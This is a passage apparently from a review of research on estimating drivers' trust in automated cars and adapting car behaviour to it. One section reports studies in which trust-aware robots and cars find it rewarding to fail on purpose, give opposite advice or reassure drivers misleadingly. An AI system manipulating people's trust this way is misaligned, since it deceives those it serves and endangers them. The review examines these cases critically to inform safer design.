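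One participant in the study tended to use the automation when trust was above 65 out of 100 and perceived risk was below 30. The other numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose the model predicts that this driver's trust is between 50 and 80. If the automation is on, the estimator can discard the values below 65, leaving 65 to 80. If the driver then gives a rating compatible with 60 to 72, the range narrows to 65 to 72. The actual method draws the boundaries more cautiously, so the same trust value can be compatible with both using and not using the automation. If no value fits all the evidence, the model must be wrong, and the estimator refits it at the next rating.

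Twenty people took part in the simulator experiment. The researchers excluded three who had not switched between automated and manual driving in the part of the drive used to fit the model, and two who crashed. They report results for 14 of the remaining 15. For 11 of these, the estimated range overlapped with at least 75% of the driver's later ratings. Most drivers appear to have given only about four such ratings, judging from the percentages, so 75% may mean three out of four.

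Agreement is also easier to reach when the estimated range is wide. Four drivers had 100% agreement, but for two of them the range covered more than a third of all possible values. For another, it covered 0.42%, which is a much stronger result. A car might act on an estimate that narrow, but it could do little with one that allowed both moderate distrust and high trust.

The researchers also predicted whether the automation would be on 15 to 60 seconds later. They compared their estimator with an open-loop model, which runs from the start of the test without new observations, and a particle filter, which tracks 1,000 guesses about the driver's state and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. The table shows the average AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random moment with the automation on than to a random moment with it off. Guessing would give an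 AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

| Seconds ahead | Open-loop model | Particle filter | Set-based estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The set-based estimator had the highest average at every prediction horizon, but results varied widely between drivers, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.24. At 15 seconds, the particle filter had a slightly higher median. Both methods did better when predicting further ahead, which is odd because prediction normally gets harder. Jeevanandam and Jain attribute their estimator's improvement to the accumulated history of reliance. Another possible reason is that the longer predictions leave out the beginning of the test period, so results for different horizons may not cover the same moments.

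Another useful test would compare the estimator with the simple rule that drivers will keep doing what they are doing now. People do not switch modes every few seconds, so the rule might predict well 15 seconds ahead. If it matched the estimator, the estimates of trust, risk and workload would add little at that range.

The estimator still requires drivers to answer questions, though less often than a questionnaire study would. Another recent Kalman filter for Level 2 and 3 driving, by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), also relies on drivers' answers. According to Jeevanandam and Jain's summary, it uses the driver's own rating of risk along with measures of attention, interventions and progress on a side task.

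The larger limitation for trust calibration is that the automation never failed in either of Jeevanandam and Jain's experiments. Participants did not know this, and their average trust tended to fall at roadworks. The models could learn how a driver reacts to a difficult-looking road, but not how the same driver reacts when the car makes a mistake. The reaction to mistakes matters more for a car that often fails at roadworks. Jeevanandam and Jain leave closed-loop tests of the estimator to future work. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues had already published a trust-management experiment in 2020 that tested a system that responds to trust.

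### Signals from the body

Skin, heart and brain signals might reveal a change in trust before the driver acts. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, drivers received eight takeover requests, with false alarms for one group and misses for another. The best of five machine-learning models predicted trust from skin response, heart rate and gaze with an F1 score of 89.1%. This score combines how many cases of each kind a model finds with how often its predictions of that kind are correct.

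Bodily signals can also change when trust ratings barely do. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 13 people as a simulated car drove normally, aggressively or hesitantly. Aggressive driving clearly lowered trust, but the effect of hesitant driving was not statistically significant. Yet frontal brain activity dropped during both aggressive and hesitant driving, and long fixations, in which the eyes rest on one point, rose from 115 in normal driving to 201 in hesitant driving.

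Li and colleagues suggest that the long fixations may reflect reduced trust in the car's decisions. A simpler possibility is that a hesitant car takes longer to cover the same route, which leaves more time for fixations of every kind. The average length of fixations fell. The researchers call their results preliminary, and a sample of 13 people is too small to settle the question. An estimator trained to treat long fixations as distrust could misclassify a driver who was only waiting at a junction.

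### Sorting drivers into types

A single model for all drivers ignores personal differences, but a model for each driver needs data that a new car does not have. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) sought a compromise by grouping people whose trust changed in similar ways. They showed 239 people online recorded drives through ten junctions. Participants rated their trust after each junction and pressed the space bar if they wanted to take over. Using data from 138 of them, the researchers identified a "confident" group and a "skeptical" one. The confident group began with more trust, lost it more slowly after poor braking and had a higher level of trust during recovery.

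Separate models for the two groups predicted trust and takeovers better than one general model or models based on simple demographic categories. But the groups differ partly in how people react to errors, and the analysis excluded drives with no errors or with errors only at the end. A car that seldom fails might therefore take months to identify its driver's group.

*Building Contextualized Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) used clustering to divide 70 student drivers into three types. The method grouped drivers with similar values on 48 features, including personality, emotions, trust ratings and whether the car had given false alarms or missed hazards. The 31 "confident copilots" kept trusting the car after errors, the trust of the 23 "myopic pragmatists" rose and fell with its recent performance, and the 16 "reluctant automators"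 had little trust throughout.

A second model identified a driver's type with an F1 score of 0.90. The researchers had derived the type labels from the same 48 features the model used, so this score doesn't show that it could recognise types on the road. The most informative feature was which version of the car the driver had experienced, so the types partly describe the car. Many of the other important features were emotions, which participants rated after the drive, too late for a car to adapt.

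Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that adaptive automation could especially help the myopic pragmatists. The car would ask for less intervention when such a driver was confident and give more feedback about its status after bad experiences. Their experiment did not test this. Asking for less intervention would fit the car to the driver's trust, which could be risky for someone whose confidence depends on the last few minutes. For example, after ten good minutes on open motorway, this driver would be most confident just before reaching roadworks.

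### What counts as the right answer

Researchers judge almost all these estimators by how well they agree with what drivers say about their trust. Yet they built the estimators because self-reports are biased, infrequent and disruptive. An estimator trained on self-reports can estimate trust more often and without interrupting the driver, but it also learns the biases in those reports.

One of Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' four test drivers gave ratings that disagreed with their behaviour. After a false alarm, this driver reported less trust but then looked at the side task more, used the automation more and scored more points. The model's estimate of trust rose, which counts as an error because the rating fell. Perhaps the driver did trust the car less but wanted to make up lost points. The false alarm may instead have annoyed the driver enough to lower the rating, but not enough to make them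 rely on the car less. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and a designer would have to decide whether the car should respond to the driver's reported trust or to their behaviour.

Drivers' behaviour depends on incentives and habit as well as trust, as the cash bonus illustrates, and Li and colleagues add workload and decisions about the task. In Jeevanandam and Jain's 2025 model, three drivers switched the automation on and off according to perceived risk alone, so their takeovers were evidence about the road ahead more than about their trust in the car. Estimating several states at once helps only if the car has a measurement that can distinguish them. Reliance alone is not enough when any of those states could explain it.

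Estimating trust gets harder once the car acts on its estimates. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) discusses cars that can talk with the driver and adjust what they do next. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance could mean that the driver has understood the situation or is doing as asked. The reply could express confidence in the car, willingness to cooperate or real readiness to drive.

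The same glance would lower the trust estimate from the Kalman filter described earlier, because it would reduce the time spent on the side task. If the car had prompted the driver because their trust seemed too high, this drop would make the prompt appear to have worked. Repeated prompts could keep the estimate low even if the driver's opinion of the car never changed.

Feng's argument is conceptual and does not show how large this effect is. Existing estimators can still be useful. Feng notes that refitting a model may be enough if its inputs already capture the relevant differences. Otherwise, the model may also need the history of the car's prompts as an input. In the Kalman filter, this would mean adding a term for how much a prompt changes gaze when trust stays the same. Researchers cannot estimate that term from drives without prompts. They also cannot estimate it from ordinary records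 of a car that chooses when to prompt, because the car might prompt mostly in easy situations or when the driver is likely to respond. Feng therefore proposes randomised comparisons of messages in simulators, with records of when the car stayed silent, and tests on new ways of interacting as well as on new drivers.

Some researchers combine estimation and action in a single model. They use partially observable decision models, which choose what the machine should do while the estimate of the person's trust is still uncertain.

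## Rules for acting on an estimate of trust

The simplest way to act on an estimate of trust is to subtract the car's estimated capability from it and intervene when the gap is larger than a set threshold. The earlier car handles about 91% of events on open road and 8% at roadworks. If a driver's estimated trust is 80 out of 100, the gap is −11 on open road and +72 at roadworks. With a threshold of 20, the car would give no warning on open road but would warn the driver before the roadworks.

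The threshold has to be large compared with the errors in the estimate. Ding and colleagues set their threshold at 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the chatbot's task. If a car used a threshold of 6 points out of 100 and its estimate of the gap was typically off by 10 points, it would classify a perfectly calibrated driver as miscalibrated about 55% of the time. A threshold of 20 points would cut this to 5%, but the car would then fail to detect a driver who overtrusted it by 25 points about 31% of the time.

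Timing can also produce a false gap between trust and trustworthiness. In one chatbot session, the testbed lowered its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness before the user saw the flawed answer, but updated its estimate of the user's trust only after the user rated that answer. The gap jumped to 0.384, then fell to 0.158 at the next step. A car would record a similar jump if it detected roadworks before the driver could see them, even if the driver was about to react sensibly.

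Some rules avoid the subtraction. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, detected overtrust from people's reliance and gave them a cue to reconsider. The 116 participants looked for potholes using a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become less reliable with the weather. This kind of rule needs no questionnaire, but it responds to reliance rather than trust.

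Wen and Mounir (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, modeled trust as changing with successes, failures and forgetting, and used simulated drives to identify thresholds at which an alert should come on. Overtrust grew after repeated good outcomes, as it tends to when a model's equations raise trust after every success. The simulation shows that an alert rule based on such thresholds can work as intended, but not how much trust makes a real driver unsafe.

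### Weighing a needless warning against silence

A designer can also set the threshold by weighing the harm from each kind of error. Suppose that staying silent towards an overtrusting driver does 10 units of harm and a needless warning does 3, in invented units. If p is the probability that the driver overtrusts the car, the expected harm is 10p for silence and 3(1 − p) for a warning. A warning does less expected harm when p is above 3/13, or about 23%, so the car should warn many drivers who probably do not overtrust it.

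The car updates the probability of overtrust as it observes the driver. Suppose the probability starts at 15%, and the driver then looks at a film for ten seconds. If 80% of overtrusting drivers and 40% of other drivers would do this, the probability rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.34), or 26%, which is enough to justify a warning.

This calculation assumes that every warning works. If only a fraction e of warnings change what an overtrusting driver does, the threshold becomes 3 / (3 + 10e). When half of them work, the car should wait until p reaches 37.5%. In the chatbot study, a fixed warning on its own left the estimate of the user's trust unchanged on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. If a car's warnings worked only 5 times in 26, the threshold would be 61%. The threshold rises because ineffective warnings still annoy drivers who did not need them.

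*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a method called the Predictive Reliance Calibrator. The method decides whether to give a person a cue by comparing how likely they are to rely on the machine with the cue and without it.

All these rules treat each warning as a separate decision. But a driver who gets several needless warnings this week may ignore a necessary one next week. To account for this, the car needs a model of how its actions affect the driver over time.

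### Planning with a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes a series of decisions by a machine that cannot see everything relevant to them. It has these parts:

- **States:** the possible conditions of the person, such as high or low trust.
- **Actions:** what the machine can do, along with any outside conditions that affect the person.
- **Transition probabilities:** how likely each state is to follow, given the present state and the action.
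- **Observations:** what the machine can measure, and how likely each measurement is in each state.
- **Rewards:** a score for each combination of state and action.
- **A discount factor:** how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

The machine assigns a probability to each hidden state. Together these probabilities are called its belief, and the machine updates them by predicting and correcting, much as a Kalman filter does. A policy assigns an action to every possible belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, so it can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

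Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, built a POMDP for hands-off city driving. Its hidden states were trust and workload, each either low or high. The observations were whether the driver was relying on the automation and where the driver was looking. The system could vary its transparency by showing or hiding coloured boxes around the cars and pedestrians in view. The car's reliability and the presence of pedestrians also affected the driver, but were outside the system's control.

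The data for fitting the model came from a simulator in which the "automation" was a recording of a researcher's driving. Sixteen people each made eight drives and could take over at any time by braking or steering. Eye tracking was inadequate for six of them, so the model uses data from ten people and 240 passages through junctions. It assumes the same probabilities for all drivers.

In the fitted model, the boxes tended to keep trust higher but also raised workload. The researchers then chose a reward that favours calibration instead of maximum trust:

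| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High trust | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The resulting policy always shows the boxes when reliability is low. At medium or high reliability, it tends to omit them when workload is high, but may still show them if there are pedestrians at the junction. Workload is not part of the reward, but it affects the policy because, in the model, current workload influences later trust.

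The choice to show the boxes at low reliability is puzzling, because the reward there is higher when trust is low, and the fitted model predicts that the boxes help to keep trust high. Akash and colleagues explain that the boxes let drivers make an informed decision. That is a good reason to show them, but the reward has no term for informed decisions.

### What the computed policy can show

Akash and colleagues computed this policy but left testing it on drivers to later work. Their result shows which display is best according to the model, so its usefulness depends on how the model defines trust, reliability and reward.

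"Trust" in the model is almost the same as reliance. The researchers used the label "high trust" for the hidden state in which drivers were more likely to rely on the automation, and they did not fit the model to trust ratings. In the fitted model, drivers with low trust never relied on the automation and drivers with high trust nearly always did. The model therefore cannot represent someone who trusts the car but takes over because they enjoy driving.

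The workload label has a similar problem. "High workload" refers to the state in which drivers' gaze was more scattered, with more looks at pedestrians and pavements. A junction with pedestrians has more to look at, so scattered gaze may partly reflect the scene rather than the driver's workload.

The researchers rated the car's "reliability" by how far before the stop line it stopped. They counted more than 15 metres as high, and less than 5 metres, or crossing the line, as low. They acknowledge that this resembles a measure of aggressive driving. It is weak evidence of competence, since a car could stop 16 metres before every line and still fail to detect cyclists.

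The policy also discounts future rewards steeply. A reward one second later counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds later for less than 1%. A POMDP can in principle account for drivers who slowly learn to ignore a display, but this one gives almost no weight to effects that take so long to appear. The approximate method used to solve it, called QMDP, assumes that there will be no uncertainty about the hidden state after the next action. The resulting policy therefore never chooses an action to find out more about the driver.

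Computed policies have also done well with people outside driving. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) had participants search buildings with advice from a simulated robot on whether to wear heavy armour. They tested three policies that varied how much information came with the advice, and found that adapting the amount of information could improve team performance compared with a non-adaptive aid. This supports the method, but the robot waited for a human decision, whereas a car keeps moving unless the driver intervenes.

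### Changing the message or changing the level

Akash and colleagues chose to adapt the display partly because it is harder to adapt the driving safely. A car that changes its physical behaviour to influence trust has to remain safe under every version of that behaviour. Adding or removing coloured boxes on the display does not change how the car steers or brakes.

Lowering the automation level for an overtrusting driver removes the function they rely on too much, but it forces them to take over when they may be watching a film. A warning keeps the function running while the driver looks up, but the driver may ignore it.

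Under the earlier loss values, warning a driver known to overtrust the car has an expected loss of 10(1 − e), because an ignored warning is no better than silence. Here e is the probability that the warning works. If a forced takeover has a loss of 6, the warning is better when it works more than 40% of the time. The 6 is also invented, and the real value would depend heavily on the time available. It might be very small a minute before the car reaches the cones and more than 10 when they are already in front of it.

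Jeevanandam and Jain suggest giving overtrusting drivers a longer lead time before a takeover. At 108 km/h, increasing the lead time from 10 to 20 seconds moves the request from 300 to 600 metres before the roadworks. This keeps the benefit of a takeover and makes it less dangerous, but the car needs data on the roadworks that far ahead, perhaps from a map. If the trust estimate is wrong, a well-calibrated driver only starts driving ten seconds earlier than necessary.

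Changing the driving style may be less risky than changing the level of automation, but it can start a feedback loop. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, modelled an automated truck following a human-driven one. The follower leaves a longer gap when the lead driver seems erratic. The lead driver may see this as overcautious, trust the follower less and drive more defensively, which makes the follower more cautious still. Their simulations produced both this downward spiral and an upward one. The researchers built the feedback into the equations, so the simulations show how a spiral could develop but not how often real drivers would enter one.

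### When misleading the driver earns the highest reward

A car that can predict how its messages change trust could use those predictions to make drivers trust it more than they should. Its reward determines whether it has an incentive to do this. If the car gets one point for every minute the automation stays on, a reassuring message at roadworks that keeps the automation on for ten more minutes adds ten points, while an accurate message that leads the driver to take over adds none.

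The reward in the city-driving model avoids this by penalising high trust when reliability is low. This works only if the car's estimate of its own reliability is accurate. If that estimate is too high, the car would treat a driver's justified doubts as undertrust and try to remove them. The chatbot testbed had this weakness because it started from a benchmark score. Its rule called for reassurance (a message beginning "The system performs well in general") before there was any evidence about the user's task.

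Encouragement can also raise confidence after the car has made a mistake. Feng points out that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore acceptance before the car's driving has improved.

A system rewarded for good outcomes instead of trust can still manipulate people. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a POMDP for a robot that clears a table while a person watches and can intervene. In tests with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory, the robot moved plastic bottles first, and a wine glass only after it had built up trust. People intervened less and the teams scored higher than with a robot that ignored trust. The robot never failed in these tests, so greater reliance was appropriate.

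The researchers then computed what the robot should do if it had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Success with the glass earned 3 points and failure lost 9, so letting the robot try had an expected value of −7.8, compared with 0 if the person intervened. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The best policy was to reach for a can first and see whether the person intervened. If the person did not, the robot inferred high trust and deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would take over the glass.

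Each bottle was worth only 0.3 points in this version, so deliberately failing with all three lost at most 0.9 points. That was worthwhile if it raised the chance that the person would intervene at the glass by more than about 12 percentage points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The result is a good argument against maximising trust, but the same reasoning could lead a car to brake badly on purpose to make its driver more careful. The researchers did not test deliberate failure on people.

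A robot's assumptions about how people respond to advice can also lead it to manipulate them. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear in a series of buildings. When the robot used a model in which distrustful people ignore advice, it did not manipulate them. When it used a model in which they do the opposite of what it recommends, its best policy at low trust was to recommend the opposite of the intended action. At moderate trust, lowering trust further could be advantageous.

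An extra reward for gaining trust mostly stopped the robot from giving misleading advice. In simulations with an accurate robot and people who did do the opposite, this correction barely changed the average mission score when trust started at 0.67 (from −798 to −801), but lowered it from −768 to −833 when trust started at 0.33. The robot also still gave misleading advice at the last building, where there were no later interactions for trust to affect. A hire car optimised for a single trip might mislead its driver for a similar reason.

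Leaving trust out of the model does not reliably prevent reverse psychology either. *ToP-ToM* (2023) trained a robot on a simulated game in which the human player's trust affected their behaviour. When the robot's model omitted trust, the best policy also used reverse psychology.

A stronger safeguard is to restrict what the machine can do. The robot could fail on purpose only because Chen and colleagues had included deliberate failure among its possible actions. In the city-driving model, the car could leave out the boxes around pedestrians but could not show a pedestrian who wasn't there. A car that writes its own messages is harder to restrict this way because, as Feng observes, rewording a message can change how much certainty or permission it implies.

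### Delays, defaults and consent

A rule with one threshold can switch back and forth because of small errors in the estimate. Suppose the estimated gap is 18, 22, 19, 21 and 17 points. With a threshold of 20, the system switches four times, although the driver's trust may not have changed. If each switch changes the level of automation, the driver may not know which functions are on. Later experiments measured the drawbacks of such mode changes.

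A common engineering remedy is to use two thresholds. If the adaptation starts above 20 and ends only below 10, the same five estimates cause one change. Another remedy is to wait until the gap has lasted a few seconds, which would also filter out some momentary gaps like those in the chatbot session. But a car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres during a five-second delay, so a delay suits an explanation on an open road better than a warning just before the cones.

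The car also needs a safe default for when the driver says nothing or gives an unclear answer. Feng argues that designers should plan the conversation and the driving together, so that the system accounts for how long the car can wait and what it will do if no answer comes. For example, the car could slow down near roadworks while it waits. It should ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve the driving decision enough to justify the attention and time the question takes.

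Asking for the driver's consent would answer part of the objection about manipulation. A car could tell the driver at the start that it estimates trust and what it changes in response, and let the driver refuse. But agreeing to a setting does not show that the driver is ready to take over, and Feng warns that stored preferences can become out of date when a software update changes what the car can do. Consent also protects overtrusting drivers poorly, because they may refuse warnings they see no need for. A designer could let those drivers choose how the car warns them, but keep the warning before roadworks compulsory.

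## Experiments with systems that respond to estimated trust

A rule that works in a model may fail with people, who can ignore a car's messages or find them irritating. Closed-loop tests, in which the system estimates each person's trust and acts on the estimate during the session, can reveal this. Azevedo-Sa et al. (2020) tested a system for Level 3 driving in *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles*. When the system detected miscalibrated trust, it changed how it communicated, encouraging drivers who undertrusted the car and warning those who overtrusted it.

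Trust rose among the undertrusting drivers and fell among the overtrusting ones, and the average period of miscalibration became about 40% shorter. The fall is stronger evidence than the rise that the system affected trust, because drivers often come to trust automation more just by using it, as they did in the on-road study of adaptive cruise control.

The study's abstract does not give the number of drivers who took part, the size of the gap that counted as miscalibration or the comparison behind the 40% figure. It includes no results for takeovers, collisions or workload, and Azevedo-Sa et al. describe better safety only as a potential benefit.

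Time spent miscalibrated is also a coarse measure, because it ignores how large the miscalibration is and when it occurs. Suppose messages cut the time a driver overtrusts the car from five minutes of a trip to three. That is a 40% reduction whether the driver overtrusted the car by 25 points or by 60. If the remaining three minutes include the approach to the roadworks, the driver may be in as much danger there as before.

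The average spell of miscalibrated trust can get shorter without much change in the total time a driver spends miscalibrated. For example, five spells of 60 seconds total 300 seconds and eight spells of 36 seconds total 288, so the average falls by 40% but the total falls by only 4%. This could happen if the messages kept pushing trust back across the threshold but it kept returning to the miscalibrated range.

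### Scoring calibration with the system's own estimator

A trust-adaptive car needs an estimate of the driver's trust to operate, and it is circular for researchers to use that same estimate to judge whether the adaptation worked. The 40% result would be much weaker evidence if its trust scores came from the estimator that triggered the messages.

Suppose a driver's trust is 70, which is the right level for the car's capabilities, but the estimate is 20 points too high. Errors of about that size occurred in the four-driver test of the Kalman filter. The car would warn the driver until the estimate fell from 90 to 70, by which point the driver's actual trust would be 50. The warnings would have lowered the driver's trust to 20 points below the right level, while the estimates would show that trust had been corrected.

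The messages can also change the estimator's inputs directly, as when a driver glances up from a film because of a prompt. Under the filter's published equation, a driver whose trust is 90 looks at a side task about 62% of the time, or 37 seconds in every minute. If a spoken warning makes this driver watch the road for ten seconds longer in that minute, the share falls to 45% and the trust estimate to about 66, even if the driver's trust has not changed. Comparing these drivers with a group who got no warnings would not remove the error, because warnings affect only the first group's glances.

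A comparison group helps with random error. Suppose a driver's true gap stays at 15 points, the car sends a message when the estimated gap exceeds 20, and each estimate has an independent error of typically 10 points. Some estimates will exceed 20 by chance, and the next one will be below 20 about 69% of the time, even if the message does nothing. The reverse happens with drivers who seem to undertrust the car. Useless messages would therefore appear to lower high trust and raise low trust, which is also what effective messages would do. Drivers who got no messages would show the same drift, so researchers could subtract it.

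The best solution is to add a second measure of trust that doesn't trigger the messages, for instance by pausing the simulation and asking drivers how much they trust the system. The choice of measure still matters, because an adaptive system could pass a test based on ratings and fail one based on behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers' ratings adjusted to the system's accuracy while their behaviour still reflected earlier trust.

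Researchers could also switch the messages off towards the end of the session to test whether their effect lasts. Walker and colleagues distinguish dispositional trust, a stable tendency to trust automation in general, from situational trust, which is specific to a situation and time. A warning before roadworks might lower situational trust for a minute without teaching the driver anything. If the driver still became more alert at the next roadworks with the messages off, the system would have had a more lasting effect.

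### Adapting the driving style and speed

A car can respond to trust by changing how it drives. Lee, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively*, tested adaptive Level 2 driving with 36 people. One mode adapted to the participant's trust at particular road events, another adapted to their preferred driving style, and a third did not adapt. Participants preferred the trust-based mode and took over less often with it.

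The comparison with a second adaptive mode is valuable because, if people simply liked a car that responded to them, the preference-based mode should have done as well. The abstract does not report the size of the differences or how well participants' trust matched what the car could do.

Fewer takeovers can be good or bad at Level 2, so a count of them cannot show whether an adaptive mode is an improvement. Suppose a drive with the fixed mode involves ten takeovers, of which two are necessary. An adaptive mode that reduces the total to six is an improvement if the four it removes were all unnecessary, but it is dangerous if they include the two necessary ones.

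The study's other findings suggest a risk in adapting driving style to trust. Participants who trusted the car more preferred more aggressive driving and tried to take over less often. If a car drove more aggressively for people who trusted it, the drivers least likely to take over would also have the least time to do so. Participants also reported more trust, and preferred more aggressive driving, at events involving pedestrians than at events involving traffic, but this does not justify leaving less room around pedestrians.

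In the master's thesis *Adapting Automated Vehicle Behavior* (Kowalski, 2023), drivers in a simulator reported their trust by moving a slider, rather than having it estimated from their behaviour, and the car's speed changed with their reports. The slider readings correlated strongly with drivers' verbal reports of trust, which suggests that the drivers understood what the slider was for.

The slider data needed processing before the car could act on them. In a first experiment, with the car at a fixed speed, Kowalski compared eight algorithms for this. Seven grouped the readings and used the most common value, while the eighth processed values in the order they arrived. The differences were not statistically significant, but the eighth detected the most changes in trust, so Kowalski used it in the adaptive experiment. Detecting more changes is useful only if the changes are real, because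 small hand movements on the slider could also alter the car's speed.

The adaptive experiment involved people who began with low trust. Their trust scores changed significantly between the start and the end, but did not differ significantly from those of people who had driven at a fixed speed, so the change may not have come from the adaptation. However, the fixed-speed data came from the first experiment, and differences between the two groups of participants could have hidden a benefit or a drawback of the adaptation.

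A driver who notices that lowering the trust slider slows the car may start using it as a speed control. A low reading could then come from someone who trusts the car completely but wants it to drive more slowly. The readings would no longer measure trust, and the automation would be adaptable, because the driver would be making the changes.

### Choosing a route that builds trust

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, used trust to choose the car's route. In an online study, they first showed 100 people videos of a car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. Each participant saw nine incidents, decided each time whether to take over, and then rated their trust. In the resulting model, trust tended to rise when people left the car in control, and to stay the same or fall when they took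 over.

The researchers put this model into a POMDP, in which the car chose the roads and the predicted driver chose whether to take over. The reward depended on what happened at each incident:

| Incident | Car handles it | Car fails | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | +3 | −9 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the lane | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| Oncoming truck in the next lane | +1 | 0 | 0 |

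A stretch of road with no incident earned 5 points. The planner produced one route using a takeover model that included trust, and another with one that did not. Both routes had the same three incidents and one empty stretch, but in different orders. The trust-based route began with the truck, followed by the empty stretch, the obstacle and the pedestrian. The other route began with the pedestrian and ended with the truck.

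Twenty-two people, with an average age of 23.7, then rode in a simulator that tilted and turned with the car's movements. Sheng and colleagues randomly assigned 11 to each route. The car announced each incident with an alarm and a text message, and participants could take over at any time. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 with buttons on the steering wheel.

The car did not use those trust readings. The researchers had fixed both routes in advance, using the average responses of the online participants, so a person's route did not change even if their trust collapsed at the first incident. The experiment therefore tested a plan based on predicted trust, not a closed-loop system that responds to measured trust.

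People on the trust-based route earned more points (F(1, 20) = 9.14). The difference was about 1.3 standard deviations, although with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.2. Those on the trust-based route also took over less often, generally reported higher trust during the drive, and afterwards rated the car's reliability and how well the route suited them more positively. Their opinions on whether the route was dangerous were roughly neutral.

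The points mostly reflect how often drivers took over. Because the car handled every incident, anyone who never took over earned 11 points on either route. Taking over lowered the score by 3 points at the pedestrian and 2 at the obstacle, and nobody took over for the truck. The planner had chosen its route to maximise this score on the assumption that trust affects takeovers, so the result supports that assumption but is not independent evidence of a better or safer drive.

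The reward function would work poorly if the car could fail. If the car has a probability p of failing to handle a pedestrian, the expected reward for leaving it in control is 3(1 − p) − 9p, which exceeds the zero reward for a takeover whenever p is below 25%. Leaving the car in control would therefore have the higher expected reward even if the car failed with one pedestrian in five. Sheng and colleagues intended the rewards to promote both safety and satisfaction, but prioritizing safety would require a far larger penalty for hitting someone.

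The change of order may also have worked simply because people in an unfamiliar simulator might be inclined to take over at the first incident, whatever it is. Putting the truck first would let them get used to the car during an incident that nobody felt they needed to handle. More practice before the drive, or a third route with another order, would help separate the effects of familiarity and trust.

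Trust on the trust-based route rose through the truck incident and the empty stretch, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. Raising trust before a hard event prevents needless takeovers if the car never fails. But if the car struggles at roadworks, the driver would reach them after several easy successes, which is how the film-watching driver came to overtrust the car.

Building trust can also lengthen the trip. In later calculations, the shortest route differed from the route with the highest trust on arrival. A driver who undertrusts the car might accept a detour around a difficult junction, but would still undertrust the car if they never saw it handle one.

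### Varying what a robot shows: a task outside driving

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, by Akash and colleagues, reports a true closed-loop test with far more participants than the driving studies, but it used a reconnaissance task instead of driving. In each mission, participants searched 15 simulated buildings as fast as possible. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside, and always took seven seconds in heavy armour.

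The robot could give its advice at three levels of transparency. At the lowest, it reported only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had measured, and the highest also added seven thermal images so participants could check for themselves.

The system estimated trust from whether participants followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to decide. The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people who had done missions with fixed transparency. They computed three policies that differed in how much weight they gave to good decisions over fast ones. The policy with equal weights never used the thermal images. The other two showed them mainly when the estimated probability of high trust was close to 1, to stop people from following bad advice.

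Two more groups, of 100 and 97 people after exclusions, tested the policies. The first group did one mission with fixed high transparency and two with adaptive policies. The second did one mission each with fixed medium transparency, fixed high transparency and the remaining adaptive policy.

Among the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The intermediate adaptive policy produced better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. The researchers conclude that adjusting the weights lets a designer trade accuracy against speed, which is a smaller benefit than improving both.

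It is uncertain how much of this benefit came from responding to the individual, because the experiment did not compare the adaptive policy with one that showed the images equally often but at random. If the adaptive policy showed them at 40% of buildings, for example, showing them at a random 40% would probably also give results between those of the fixed levels. The estimates of trust and workload would have proved useful if the adaptive policy led to better decisions than the random one in the same amount of time.

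As in the city-driving model, trust here is almost the same thing as behaviour, since people with low trust reject the advice 99.71% of the time and people with high trust accept it 97.87% of the time. But sensible people would reject some of the advice. The robot was right 70% of the time and half the buildings contained gunmen, so following a recommendation of light armour took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour.

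Someone who knew exactly how reliable the robot was, and had no other evidence, should have worn heavy armour every time, accepting every recommendation of heavy armour and rejecting every recommendation of light armour. Under the model, this person's trust would appear to rise and fall from one building to the next, although their opinion of the robot never changed. The participants had not learned the robot's failure rate, but the example shows why agreement with the robot's recommendations is a poor substitute for a separate measure of calibration.

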